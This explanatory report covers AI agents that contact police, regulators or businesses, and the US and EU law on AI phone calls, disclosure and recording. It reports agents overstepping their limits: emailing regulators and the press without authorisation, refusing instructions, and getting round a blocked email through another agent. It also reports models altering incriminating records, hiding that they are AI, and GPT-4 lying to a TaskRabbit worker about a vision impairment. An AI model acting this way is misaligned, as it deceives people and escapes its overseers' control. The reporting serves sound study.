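Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a Claude-based agent, Claudius, run small shops from vending machines in Anthropic's offices. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* describes an earlier simulation in which the agent closed the business after ten days without sales. When a $2 fee kept coming out of the account, the agent drafted an email to the FBI's cybercrime division about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It refused instructions to continue the business, calling the case "solely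 a law enforcement matter". The email was never sent. If it had reached a real office, staff would have had to read a report of a serious crime to find out that it was about a $2 fee.

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes a more plausible case. The model was working as an assistant at a fictional drug company and found records suggesting that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators and falsely report three patients' deaths as unrelated to the drug. Its instructions were to "act boldly in service of your values". When a user asked a loosely related question, the model emailed the US drug regulator and a government fraud hotline before the user could intervene, copying the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica.

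Similar behaviour appeared with subtler instructions. Anthropic considered such reporting "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. The risk is serious because an agent sees only the files it is given. A folder that looks like a plan for fraud might be a training exercise, and an official would have to make enquiries to find out.

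Other companies' models behaved the same way in SnitchBench, a 2025 test inspired by the system card, according to results reported by the programmer Simon Willison. The tested models contacted the government in 77.8% of runs and the media in 18.9% when they were told to act boldly and given email access. Four models, including Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2 Flash, contacted the government every time, but o4-mini did so in about a quarter of its runs.

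#### Newer models

Newer models seem more reluctant to contact outsiders, at least in one demanding scenario. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 13 models in a simulated AI company that was about to publish a misleading safety result, and counted how often each model sent confidential information outside the company without permission. This happened in 9 of 260 runs, or about 3%. Claude Opus 4.7 did it most often, in 3 of its 20 runs, while six models did it once each and the other six never did.

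This figure comes from a different test than SnitchBench's 77.8%, so comparing the two does not measure progress. In the newer scenario, the company's leadership had answered the agent's concerns and told it to drop them. The researchers also adjusted the scenario while testing particular models, so they caution against using the results to rank models.

The count also leaves out cases where an agent helps a person who then contacts outsiders. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, deployed under the name Atlas, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to make sure he had seen the problem. After the company published the result anyway, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, played by another AI model, and drafted a question for her to post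 to researchers at other companies. Blocking an agent's outgoing email or phone line therefore does not fully prevent it from bringing in outsiders.

Models also fail in the opposite direction. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau and Fung, 2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where a company would profit from hiding fraud and harm to a person, and most chose to suppress the evidence. Lynch and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 fail in both directions in a simulated business closure. It altered records that could incriminate the founder in 13 of 20 runs, but in another run it warned his investors after he had told it to stop. A low reporting rate may therefore mean that a model leaves such decisions to people, or that it helps cover up the crime.

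### What AI companies allow

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, tells Claude to rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now. It accepts that such whistleblowing could be justified in principle, but does not consider Claude's judgement good enough yet. In summer 2026, OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also barred models from "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality (e.g., whistleblowing, vigilantism)" (quoted in Lynch and colleagues). Google had published no comparable document for Gemini by then. Anthropic and OpenAI both want a model that discovers wrongdoing to raise the matter with its user or refuse to continue.

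For most crimes this is the right default. Fraud at a drug company can kill people, but a regulator rarely needs to know within the next minute, so there is time for a person to check the evidence and decide. But a dishonest user can ignore the agent's objection, and the company's victims may never learn of the fraud.

These rules govern what the model does, but the company's own staff may still contact the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examine conversations in which users appear to be planning violence, and may alert police to an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not then refer cases of self-harm to police, citing users' privacy. The following month it said that if a user under 18 was considering suicide, it would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Reviewers check what the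 software flags, much as guards check burglar alarms under verified response, and the AI company pays for the reviewers.

Many lesser problems belong on a non-emergency line or an online form. Devon and Cornwall Police ask people to go online if they can, or call 101, to report crimes that are no longer in progress. Some US dispatch centres use AI to answer non-emergency calls. The startup Aurelian sells them a voice agent that takes reports of noise or bad parking and transfers emergencies to a person. A user's agent can report a badly parked car to such a system without taking up a dispatcher's time, though someone still has to deal with the car.

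### Sending people to crisis lines

Chatbots commonly give distressed users the number of a crisis line. *Claude's Constitution* requires Claude to point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if the business deploying it has told it to stick to another subject.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported that month. If one in a hundred of them phoned a crisis line because of the chatbot, lines around the world would take 12,000 additional calls a week. The one in a hundred is an assumption, which crisis lines could replace with a measured figure by asking some callers, at the end of a conversation, how they found the number.

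Unlike the calls skiers' phones made, these would come from people who needed to talk. If they lengthen the wait, the remedy is more counsellors, and AI companies that send callers to a charity could reasonably help to pay for them. Referrals also cause few false calls, because someone who doesn't need the hotline number, such as a novelist asking about a character's overdose, can ignore it.

An agent that phones the crisis line itself removes that safeguard. The counsellor needs to talk to the distressed person, so the agent can do little except wait on hold and fetch its user when someone answers. If the user has put the phone down by then, the counsellor has a report that somebody may be suicidal but can't talk to them. An agent can offer to connect the call, but it should dial only when the user agrees and is on the phone, and it should never hold several places in the queue or keep redialling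 in the background.

### Call at once, or ask a person first?

The case for letting an agent call is strongest when its user cannot. If a man who lives alone tells his assistant that his chest hurts and then stops replying, asking him again may achieve nothing. An AI agent could be more useful to the operator than a crash detector because it could give his address and medication, report what he said and when, and stay on the line to answer questions. Silent calls from Android phones took so long to handle partly because operators had to call back to learn anything.

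A simple calculation also seems to favour calling. If *p* is the chance that the emergency is real, *L* the harm a call would prevent and *F* the cost of a false call, the agent should call when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

In the example with 100 false alarms and five real ones, *p* is 1 in 21, so calling is worthwhile if *L* is more than 20 times *F*. At 20 minutes each, 20 false calls take less than seven hours of staff time, which most people would accept to save a life.

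*L* should include only emergencies that nobody else would have reported in time. A crash on a busy road, for example, usually has witnesses. *F* must also include the delay to other callers, which may be negligible at a large call centre but dangerous where only two people answer calls. The calculation also compares calling with doing nothing, but the agent could usually ask its user first and wait 20 seconds for a reply. If most users with a false alarm reply, asking prevents most false calls and delays real ones by up to 20 seconds.

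Users may also have good reasons to refuse a call for help. Someone with suicidal thoughts may want to talk to a friend and fear a visit from armed police. A woman hiding from a violent partner may not want officers at the door while he is at home. An agent that infers danger from text can mistake a joke, a song lyric or an old memory for a present threat. Somebody could also send the agent a false message to bring police to its user's home, a form of harassment known as swatting.

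The best default is to ask the user first. If she answers, the agent should follow her decision and offer to dial. If she does not, it should try a contact she has named in advance or a monitoring centre staffed by people, who can then call the emergency line. The agent should call the line directly only if she agreed to this beforehand, it cannot reach a person quickly and there is strong evidence of danger to life, such as a crash reading or a call for help that breaks off. Even then, the call needs a legal basis, because US law restricts artificial-voice calls to emergency lines. Grok Bot's terms also forbid its users to attempt such calls.

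Emergency centres should help set the threshold for calling, since they know how many false calls they can handle. EENA's *False Calls Originating from Android Devices Acknowledged by Handset Operators* asks companies that add automatic calling to involve call centres as early as possible. Apple sent a representative to the Summit County dispatch centre in Colorado to watch the alerts come in, but only after its automatic calling feature was on sale and skiers' phones were already calling.

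## What does the law require of a machine that calls people?

The United States has restricted automated calls to emergency lines since 1991, when Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). Congress was mainly concerned with robocalls, the sales pitches and recorded messages that companies send to thousands of phones. Many AI agents instead call companies on behalf of customers. The Act still covers some of these calls because it applies to anyone who uses an artificial voice. The most relevant European Union rule, which covers what an agent must disclose, has applied only since August 2026.

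### May the agent call?

The text of the Act, *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* in the U.S. Code, bans artificial-voice calls to certain lines unless the person called has agreed beforehand or the call has an emergency purpose. The ban covers four kinds of line:

- emergency lines, including 911 and the emergency lines of hospitals, doctors, poison control centres, fire services and police
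- patients' and guests' rooms in hospitals, care facilities and homes for the elderly
- mobile phones, and any service that charges the person called for the call
- home landlines, with some exceptions for non-commercial and other calls

The ban therefore does not cover a police station's ordinary number, or a hospital's appointment desk unless it shares a line with the emergency department. The list does not mention suicide crisis lines, though a court could well treat one as an emergency line.

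The emergency exception is broad. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, defines emergency purposes in *Delivery restrictions*, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The definition includes calls made necessary "in any situation affecting the health and safety of consumers". A call an agent makes to 911 because its user has collapsed should qualify. It is less clear whether the exception covers a call made because the agent mistook a song lyric for a threat. The Act refers to the purpose of the call, so an honest mistake may be lawful. A developer whose agents kept making the same mistake would have a weaker defence.

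#### Why AI voices count as artificial

Congress wrote the Act long before software could hold a conversation, but in February 2024 the FCC (2024) confirmed that its restrictions on artificial voices cover current AI systems that generate human voices. According to LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024), the agency refused to exempt technology that is the "functional equivalent" of a live caller, so callers cannot avoid the restrictions by showing that their software converses as well as a person. The FCC had taken the same view in 2020 of soundboards, which let a call-centre worker play recorded phrases in reply to the other person.

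The ruling applies even when a person on the call controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). So a man with a severe stammer who types his words for software to speak is making an artificial-voice call, just as an autonomous agent is.

The Act restricts calls that use either an artificial voice or an autodialer, a device that can generate random or sequential phone numbers and dial them. The FCC used the same definition in its September draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes the law more narrowly. Under its description, a scam call in a cloned voice is legally not a robocall unless the scammer also uses an autodialer. An AI agent that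 looks up a company's number and calls it is not an autodialer, so this narrower description would leave out its calls.

Courts may disagree with the FCC about AI voices. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts do not have to follow the agency's interpretation of the Act in private lawsuits. A judge would probably still find that a computer-generated voice is "artificial", since that is the word's ordinary meaning.

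#### Ordinary business lines

The TCPA has no general ban on artificial-voice calls to ordinary business landlines. An agent can call a restaurant's landline to book a table, or the landlines of 50 restaurants to compare prices, without first getting consent. The Congressional Research Service notes that businesses have protection mainly against automated calls to their mobile phones. The Act requires the FCC to consider rules that would let businesses avoid artificial-voice calls they have not agreed to, but the agency's calling restrictions contained no such rule in July 2026.

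The Act forbids anyone to use an autodialer in a way that ties up two or more lines of a multi-line business at once. This rule does not extend to artificial voices. Ten AI agents that look up an insurer's number and fill ten of its lines would not break it, even though the insurer's other callers would get the same busy signal.

Many small businesses take calls on a mobile phone, and the Act protects those numbers even if the owner uses them for work. If a plumber paints his mobile number on his van, an agent needs his consent to call it. The FCC said in 1992 that people who knowingly give out a number have in effect permitted calls to it, unless they say otherwise. The plumber has probably agreed to calls from customers, but he may not have expected calls from their software. To be safe, a developer could check which numbers are mobiles and ask those businesses for consent before an agent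 calls.

Under the rules in force in July 2026, the plumber can also withdraw his consent in any reasonable way, and the caller must comply within ten business days. The FCC's September draft would let callers choose a single way for people to withdraw consent. If that became law, telling the agent "don't call again" might no longer be enough, and he might have to find the right web page or phone number instead.

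Read literally, the Act's ban also covers toll-free support lines, the ones consumer agents call most. The Act protects any service "for which the called party is charged for the call", and companies pay for calls to their toll-free numbers. A company that prints its number on every bill has arguably agreed to receive customers' calls on it, so the outcome could depend on whether that consent extends to AI agents. The company could remove much of the doubt by stating on its website whether it accepts their calls.

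Some state laws go further. Indiana and Minnesota restrict devices that dial a number and play a synthesised message, even if the message isn't advertising. They are two of the five states where Google does not phone businesses for customers. Lawmakers wrote these rules for recorded announcements, and it is debatable whether a conversation counts as a message. A company with Google's resources can leave out states where the law is unclear, but a user who builds her own agent may not know about these laws.

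A bill in Congress would give small businesses more rights against robocalls, but only against calls that try to sell something. *Mullin, Durbin, Schakowsky, Introduce Bicameral Bill to Crack Down on Illegal Robocalls* (2026), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, describes a proposal to let every phone subscriber, including a small business, seek damages after a single telemarketing call made without consent. A garage would gain no right to sue over an agent's call asking the price of an oil change, because the agent is not selling anything.

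#### Callers with disabilities

The 2024 ruling created a risk for people who need an artificial voice to use the phone. In August 2024, the FCC proposed to exempt artificial-voice calls made by people with speech or hearing disabilities from the requirements to get consent and identify the caller, as long as the calls contain no advertising (*Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). The agency expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family who would welcome them.

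The proposal would cover any technology designed to help these callers communicate by phone. Software that speaks a deaf woman's typed words clearly qualifies. An agent that phones her insurer and handles the whole call without her is a harder case, because she might use the same product in the same way if she could hear. A sensible test would be whether the technology gives her access to a call that others can make for themselves. A call her agent conducts for her would pass this test, but 50 calls it makes to compare prices would not.

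The exemption would also not cover calls to emergency lines, because the FCC proposed it under powers that cover only home and mobile phones. A caller who uses an artificial voice to reach 911 or a poison control centre would still rely on the emergency exception. That should be enough in a real emergency, but explicit protection would be safer because a caller who cannot speak would not have to interpret a federal regulation.

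### Must the agent disclose that it is an AI?

US federal rules require every artificial-voice message to begin by clearly identifying the person or business responsible for starting the call, and to give a phone number for them during or after the message. The rules don't require the machine to disclose that it is a machine. The identification and phone number requirements also apply to calls to business landlines, so an agent calling a restaurant's landline must meet them even though it needs no consent to call.

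An agent could comply by saying "I'm calling for Anna Weber" and giving her number, while letting the employee assume it is a human assistant. The FCC acknowledged in its 2024 proposal that its rules do not require callers to disclose the technology they use. It proposed that callers using AI-generated voices disclose this at the start of each call, and asked whether a special tone or symbol would also help. The comment period ended in October 2024, but the regulations in force on 20 July 2026 did not include the requirement.

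The U.S. Senate version of the pending *QUIET Act* (2025) would require anyone who makes a robocall and "uses artificial intelligence to emulate a human being" to disclose the AI at the start of the call. The bill defines a robocall to include any call in an artificial voice, whatever kind of line it reaches. The definition excludes some equipment that needs substantial human involvement, but this exclusion does not apply to artificial voices, so a user could not avoid the duty by approving each call.

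The bill would also double the maximum penalties when someone uses AI to impersonate another person in order to defraud or harm. Senators John Curtis and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 4 December 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the same day. Congress Docket (2025), an unofficial tracker, lists no later action. The House has its own version, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass one first, though sponsors often reintroduce such bills.

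#### State bot laws

California has had a law on undisclosed bots for years, but passed it in response to deceptive accounts on the internet. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the law covers bots that communicate online with people in California. Someone using a bot breaks the law only if they intend both to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity and to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

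An agent that disputes a phone bill will usually meet none of these conditions. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, and a voice on a telephone line isn't one. The user may not care whether the employee thinks the agent is human, and she wants a refund, which is neither a sale nor a vote. The law may not cover even an agent that pretends to be human to get a cheaper contract, because it uses the phone.

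Since 2025, a separate California law on automated phone calls has required callers who play a prerecorded message to disclose if AI generated the voice. This requirement probably does not apply to an agent, because it generates its replies during the call.

Utah and Maine have broader rules on AI in commerce. In Utah, a business must tell a consumer that they are dealing with generative AI if they clearly ask. Maine forbids businesses to use a chatbot that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, unless they disclose that it isn't. These laws protect consumers from companies' bots. They offer little to a support employee who answers a call from a consumer's bot, because the employee isn't acting as a consumer.

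#### Article 50 in the European Union

The EU's AI Act protects the employee more directly. Article 50(1), which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that "the natural persons concerned" learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is the company or person that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

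The article does not specify whether "the natural persons concerned" include people the agent phones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, adopted on 20 July 2026, interpret the phrase to include them. The guidelines apply the duty to agents that deal with the people instructing them or with others while carrying out a task, such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. They explicitly include people who act for a company or other legal entity, such as a receptionist or support worker.

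The guidelines also go further than the wording of Article 50(1), which requires only that an agent disclose that it is an AI. Under the guidelines, it must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. This is useful to a hotel clerk, for example, who needs a name for the booking. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the article. A provider that ignored the additional requirement would have a reasonable argument in court.

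When a developer does not know in advance whether its agent will reach a person or another machine, the guidelines call for a design that makes the agent disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. For phone calls, they recommend a spoken statement at the beginning, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate. A distinctive tone can supplement the statement but not replace it. A vague reference to an "assistant" is not enough, so an agent that introduces itself as "Anna's assistant" would not meet the guidelines. Grok Bot's announcement that a "virtual assistant" is calling may not meet them either, if the product is ever allowed to call people in Europe.

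An agent usually has to tell each person only once, clearly and at first contact, that it is an AI. If a support worker transfers the call, the agent must also tell the colleague who picks up. It must answer truthfully when somebody asks whether it is human, and correct anyone who seems confused about this. It doesn't need to give notice during a recorded menu or on hold, because there is nobody to inform.

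#### When an AI caller is obvious

Article 50(1) makes an exception when a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. Under the guidelines, this exception covers only cases that leave "almost no doubt", and general awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. A developer would therefore find it difficult to argue that support staff need no announcement because they hear AI voices every day.

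A robotic voice makes it more obvious that the caller is an AI. The audience also matters. The guidelines accept that trained professionals may recognise a tool that only they use, such as a coding assistant for software developers or an internal assistant for staff who know how it works. But a support worker has not chosen the caller's software or learned to use it, and most of her calls may still come from people. An agent with a human-sounding voice should therefore say that it is an AI, even to an experienced call-centre employee.

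#### Who escapes the duty

Article 50(1) of the AI Act places the duty to disclose on the provider of a consumer agent, not on its user. The Act also exempts people whose use is purely personal from the obligations of deployers, its term for those who use AI systems under their own authority. A private user who tells an agent to pass as human therefore doesn't breach Article 50, but the provider does if the agent follows the instruction.

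The law covers foreign providers if people in the EU use the output of their systems. The guidelines make an allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use, but a company whose agent lets subscribers dial Italian numbers could hardly claim it didn't foresee calls to people in Italy.

The disclosure duty does not cover most AI-written letters. If a claimant has a chatbot draft an application to a German social court and mails it herself, the judge never interacts directly with the system, so Article 50(1) doesn't require the claimant to mention the chatbot. An agent that emails the court on its own would have to disclose that it is an AI. A person who properly reviews and sends the text is still the one communicating, but the guidelines warn providers against avoiding disclosure just because a person could review the text.

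### Who is responsible for the call?

A plumber who receives an unlawful artificial-voice call on his mobile can sue under the TCPA for $500 per violation or his actual loss, whichever is greater, and a court can triple the amount if the caller broke the law knowingly. A company whose product made 1,000 such calls could face claims of at least $500,000. Government penalties may be less of a threat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department for collection between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. The department often could not find the robocallers, but it would be able to find a company like Google or Meta.

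It is harder to determine who made the call. The FCC said in 2015 that it considers who takes the steps needed to place a call and who is so involved that they should count as having initiated it. A user who chooses a company, supplies its number and approves the call looks like the caller. If a driver needs new brakes and Google decides which five garages to phone, Google looks more like the caller. Many agents fall between these cases, because the user sets a goal and the software decides that a call is necessary.

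A developer's terms can make the user pay, as Grok Bot's do, but the plumber never accepted those terms. He can still sue the developer and leave it to argue with the user about who bears the cost. A developer with valuable assets therefore still has a reason to control its agents' calls.

Users also risk being bound by what their agents agree to. Most US states, including California, have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts between a person and an "electronic agent". This term means an automated program that acts without someone reviewing each step. A user whose agent accepts a two-year contract may therefore have to keep to it. The result could depend on what she authorised and what the employee on the call had reason to believe.

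A Canadian case suggests that courts will be reluctant to blame the software itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong advice that its website chatbot gave a passenger. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case does not bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a company's bot rather than a customer's. But the same reasoning applies to customers, and a person who chooses to let software speak for her should not be able to disown its mistakes.

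A business usually has no claim over a lawful call that wastes its time. Neither the TCPA nor the AI Act makes anyone pay for wasted staff time. If an agent's mistaken booking leaves a restaurant table empty, the restaurant may have a contract claim against the user, but the claim is rarely worth a lawyer's fee. New EU rules on defective products, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they allow claims by individuals for injury, damaged property or lost data and don't cover a restaurant's lost income.

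### Who must agree to a recording?

US federal law generally allows recording a phone call if one party consents, but California's Penal Code requires the consent of everyone on a confidential call. A separate section extends this requirement to calls involving mobile or cordless phones, even if they are not confidential. People recorded in violation of these sections can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater.

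Announcing the recording at the start of the call is a common way to get consent, since anyone who stays on the line after hearing it has arguably agreed. But an employee's silence is weaker evidence of agreement than a customer's, because her employer may require her to stay on the line. The company's own message that "this call may be recorded" does not clearly establish consent to the caller's recording either. It tells callers about the company's recording, though it also makes it harder for the company to argue that the conversation was confidential.

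In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation treats an employee's recorded voice as personal data. A company that processes the recording needs a legal basis and must explain what it does with it. Private users are largely exempt when they act for purely personal purposes, but the companies that supply their tools are not. National law can add criminal penalties, such as up to three years in prison in Germany for recording someone's private speech without authorisation.

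A developer could avoid much of this by not storing audio. The agent still has to process speech to reply, but it can discard the sound within seconds and give the user a short summary. The developer would still have some data protection duties, and a full transcript may raise some of the same concerns as a recording. Without a recording, it is also harder to show who was right if the company denies that its employee promised a refund.

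### Can an agent demand a human?

California's new customer service law, AB 1609, will require large companies to let customers ask for a human during regular business hours. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text, which covers private businesses with more than $500 million in annual national revenue. PYMNTS gives the start date as 1 January 2027. When a customer asks for a human, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once an employee has answered, the business must also try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total waiting time under an hour.

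Lawmakers passed the law because people were tired of companies' bots. In its analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote of customer service chatbots that "everybody hates them". The sponsor was a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that wants companies to employ people to answer customers. The law also requires a company to disclose its chatbot if customers are likely to mistake it for a human, but it places no equivalent duty on a customer whose own chatbot calls the company.

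The law defines a customer as "a natural person residing in California" and does not mention customers' AI agents. An agent is not a natural person, so it has no right of its own. The question is whether it can exercise its user's right for her.

When a customer asks for a person, the company must accept common commands, menu selections or spoken requests. The law does not require her to press the key or say the words herself. If she can ask through a relative or a text-to-speech device, there is no obvious reason why she could not ask through an agent. The agent's legal status matters little here, since the account and the complaint are still the customer's. The most natural reading is that a request she authorised counts as hers.

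**Talking to the employee.** The company has to connect "a customer" with a human. If an agent waits on hold and then brings its user onto the line, the user can reasonably expect the employee to help her. If the agent conducts the conversation itself, the claim to the employee's help is much weaker. The company could refuse and offer to speak to the customer instead, which would serve the law's purpose at least as well. It would also have good reason to be careful about giving account details to a machine.

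**Insisting on 15 minutes.** The company can choose to offer an appointment instead of an immediate connection. It could offer to call the customer's registered number the next morning, and an agent could not demand to speak to somebody straight away. This lets the company easily serve its customers without having employees talk to their software, but it is less convenient for a customer who delegated the call because she has no time to talk.

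Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer whose agent is turned away cannot sue under it. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company meets the good-faith requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to comply. A prosecutor is unlikely to bring a first case against a company that offered to call the customer back.

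An agent can therefore probably ask for a human on its user's behalf, but probably cannot insist that the human deal with it. A company could still have trouble meeting the deadline if many agents ask at once. At the ten-person support desk described earlier, three more calls an hour raised the average wait from 10 minutes to 28. The company would then have to hire more staff, schedule appointments or find a lawful way to send agents elsewhere.

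The law does not cover several of the services that AI agents call, including small businesses, public offices and channels reserved for dealings between businesses. Those channels could include the lines that medical practices use to reach insurers. The law also exempts consumer reporting agencies and most communications by hospitals about care or payment.

EU law gives consumers no general right to a human on every customer service call. Since June 2026, it has given them the right to request human help from companies that sell financial services online through tools such as chatbots, before they sign a contract and in some cases afterwards.

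### The same bill in Sacramento and Munich

Suppose the customer with the $60 roaming charge lives in Sacramento, and her agent calls her phone company's toll-free number in February 2027. Another customer, in Munich, has the same problem with a German phone company and uses an agent sold in the EU.

| | Sacramento | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent call? | Probably, if publishing the number counts as consent to AI callers | Yes; EU limits on automated calls concern marketing |
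| What must it disclose? | Who is responsible for the call, and their phone number | That it is an AI and, under the guidelines, whom it acts for |
| May it record the call? | With everyone's consent, if the call is confidential or uses a mobile or cordless phone | With the employee's consent |
| Can the customer demand a human? | Possibly not, because of an exemption for phone companies | No general right |

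AB 1609 may not give the Sacramento customer a right to reach a person, because it exempts telecommunications services that are subject to California's service-quality rules for phone companies and comply with them. Whether her mobile plan qualifies for the exemption depends on those rules. She would have a clearer right if an airline or online shop of the same size had overcharged her.

The two calls differ most if the employee asks, "Are you a real person?" In Munich, the agent should already have said that it is an AI, and its provider breaks the AI Act if the design lets it say yes. In Sacramento, no AI-specific law clearly forbids the agent from saying yes on a phone call, although general fraud laws apply if it uses the lie to obtain money dishonestly. A customer with a genuine claim to her $60 might not be committing fraud, because her agent would have deceived the employee only about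 whether the caller was human.

The employee in either city may hang up on the agent unless her employer forbids it. Neither the TCPA nor Article 50 requires a company to talk to a machine, even one that has followed all the rules. The company still owes its customer an answer about the bill, so refusing the agent may only mean that the customer has to make the call herself.

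## Do the people who answer know they are serving a machine, and have they agreed?

An employee who knows that an AI agent is calling can hang up or ask to speak to its user. But she may not be able to tell an AI voice from a human one. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a survey experiment with 4,100 US adults, people who often used AI were no better at identifying AI voices than people who never did. If an agent does not say that it is an AI, many staff will serve it as they would a person.

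### A weekend of calls to Irish pubs

Over the St Patrick's Day weekend in March 2026, Matt Cortland, an AI engineer in London, had a voice agent phone more than 3,000 pubs across Ireland to ask the price of a pint of Guinness. Staff at 2,052 pubs answered and more than 1,000 gave a price, according to Tech.eu's *Meet Rachel* (2026), but only a handful seemed to realise they were talking to software. *A man used AI to call 3,000 Irish bartenders* (Angelo, 2026) drew the same conclusion from some of the transcripts.

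To make the agent believable, Cortland named it Rachel, tried dozens of voices and settled on a Northern Irish accent that would make coming in "for a wee drink" sound natural. The agent confirmed that it was an AI if asked, but did not volunteer it. Early versions repeated the price back to the bartender, but Cortland dropped this because the longer calls gave people time to grow suspicious. The change saved staff a few seconds, but it also removed a check against mishearing and gave them less chance to notice that the caller was an AI.

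Most of the exchanges Tech.eu reports were friendly. A bartender in Kilkenny offered to buy the caller a pint, and in Cavan someone from the kitchen went behind the bar to look up the price. But a bartender in Tipperary swore at the agent. Pat Hayes, who owns a pub in Thurles, found out only later and called it "a good laugh". He thinks published prices keep pubs honest.

Many people would probably react like Hayes to a short call about something harmless. Still, the Kilkenny bartender was being kind to a customer who did not exist, and the kitchen worker might not have left the kitchen on one of the busiest weekends of the year if they had known the caller was a machine. The project cost Cortland about €200, or ten cents for each pub that answered. If each call took half a minute, staff spent about 17 hours on the phone in total.

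### Do voice agents admit to being machines?

Staff who suspect they are serving an AI can ask whether they are. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers described conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other side was an AI. People asked directly in only 31% of their replies and did not probe at all in 37%. Other replies included questions about the speaker's life ("Are you married?") and tasks for the speaker to do.

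The researchers then gave 17 text models and six speech models a role, such as a bank's customer service worker, and asked them the direct questions. The instructions did not mention disclosure. The speech models disclosed that they were AI in 10% to 57% of their answers, depending on the model, and the text models in 8% to 92%. The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. Among speech models, wording accounted for 37% of the variation and the model for 10%. An employee who asks the same agent twice in different words may therefore get different answers.

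If 31% of staff asked directly, these figures suggest that the question would expose the agent in roughly 18% of calls (0.31 × 0.57) with the speech model that disclosed most often, and in 3% with the one that disclosed least often. Staff can ask again, and indirect questions may sometimes work, but a busy support worker has less reason to probe than a participant whose task was to find out.

#### Instructions to hide it

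A developer can lower these disclosure rates with a one-sentence instruction. When the researchers told the best-performing models never to say that they were AI, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in close to 90% of cases when it had no role to play, but in under 5% when given this instruction.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on six text models. When instructed to hide that they were AI, all six disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" at the beginning helped a little, but the rate stayed below 25%. A harmless instruction to play a 20-year-old woman called Jane also reduced disclosure, from nearly 100% to under 50% in most of the text models. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, asked three commercial models with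 a human persona whether they were bots, 300 times in total, and they never disclosed that they were.

The leading developers have since released newer models, whose rates may differ. The models in these tests played roles such as a company's support worker or an online companion, rather than a customer's agent phoning a support desk.

A fixed announcement, like the one on Grok Bot's calls, does not depend on how the model answers, but people who build their own agents can leave it out, as Cortland did. Gausen and colleagues therefore want developers to build disclosure into the model, so that it tells the truth about being an AI whenever someone asks, whatever role it is playing. They do not require it to volunteer the information, because reminders would spoil role-play that users have chosen. Support workers have not chosen a role-play, so an agent that phones them should disclose that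 it is an AI without being asked.

#### The hired worker

A model may also hide what it is without being told to. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a safety test by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

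The testers helped the model with parts of the task, so the episode does not show what the model could have done alone. But the worker was given a false answer to a question, and that answer may well have decided whether they helped. The worker had also agreed to do a paid errand, not to take part in a safety test.

#### Can the company's software tell?

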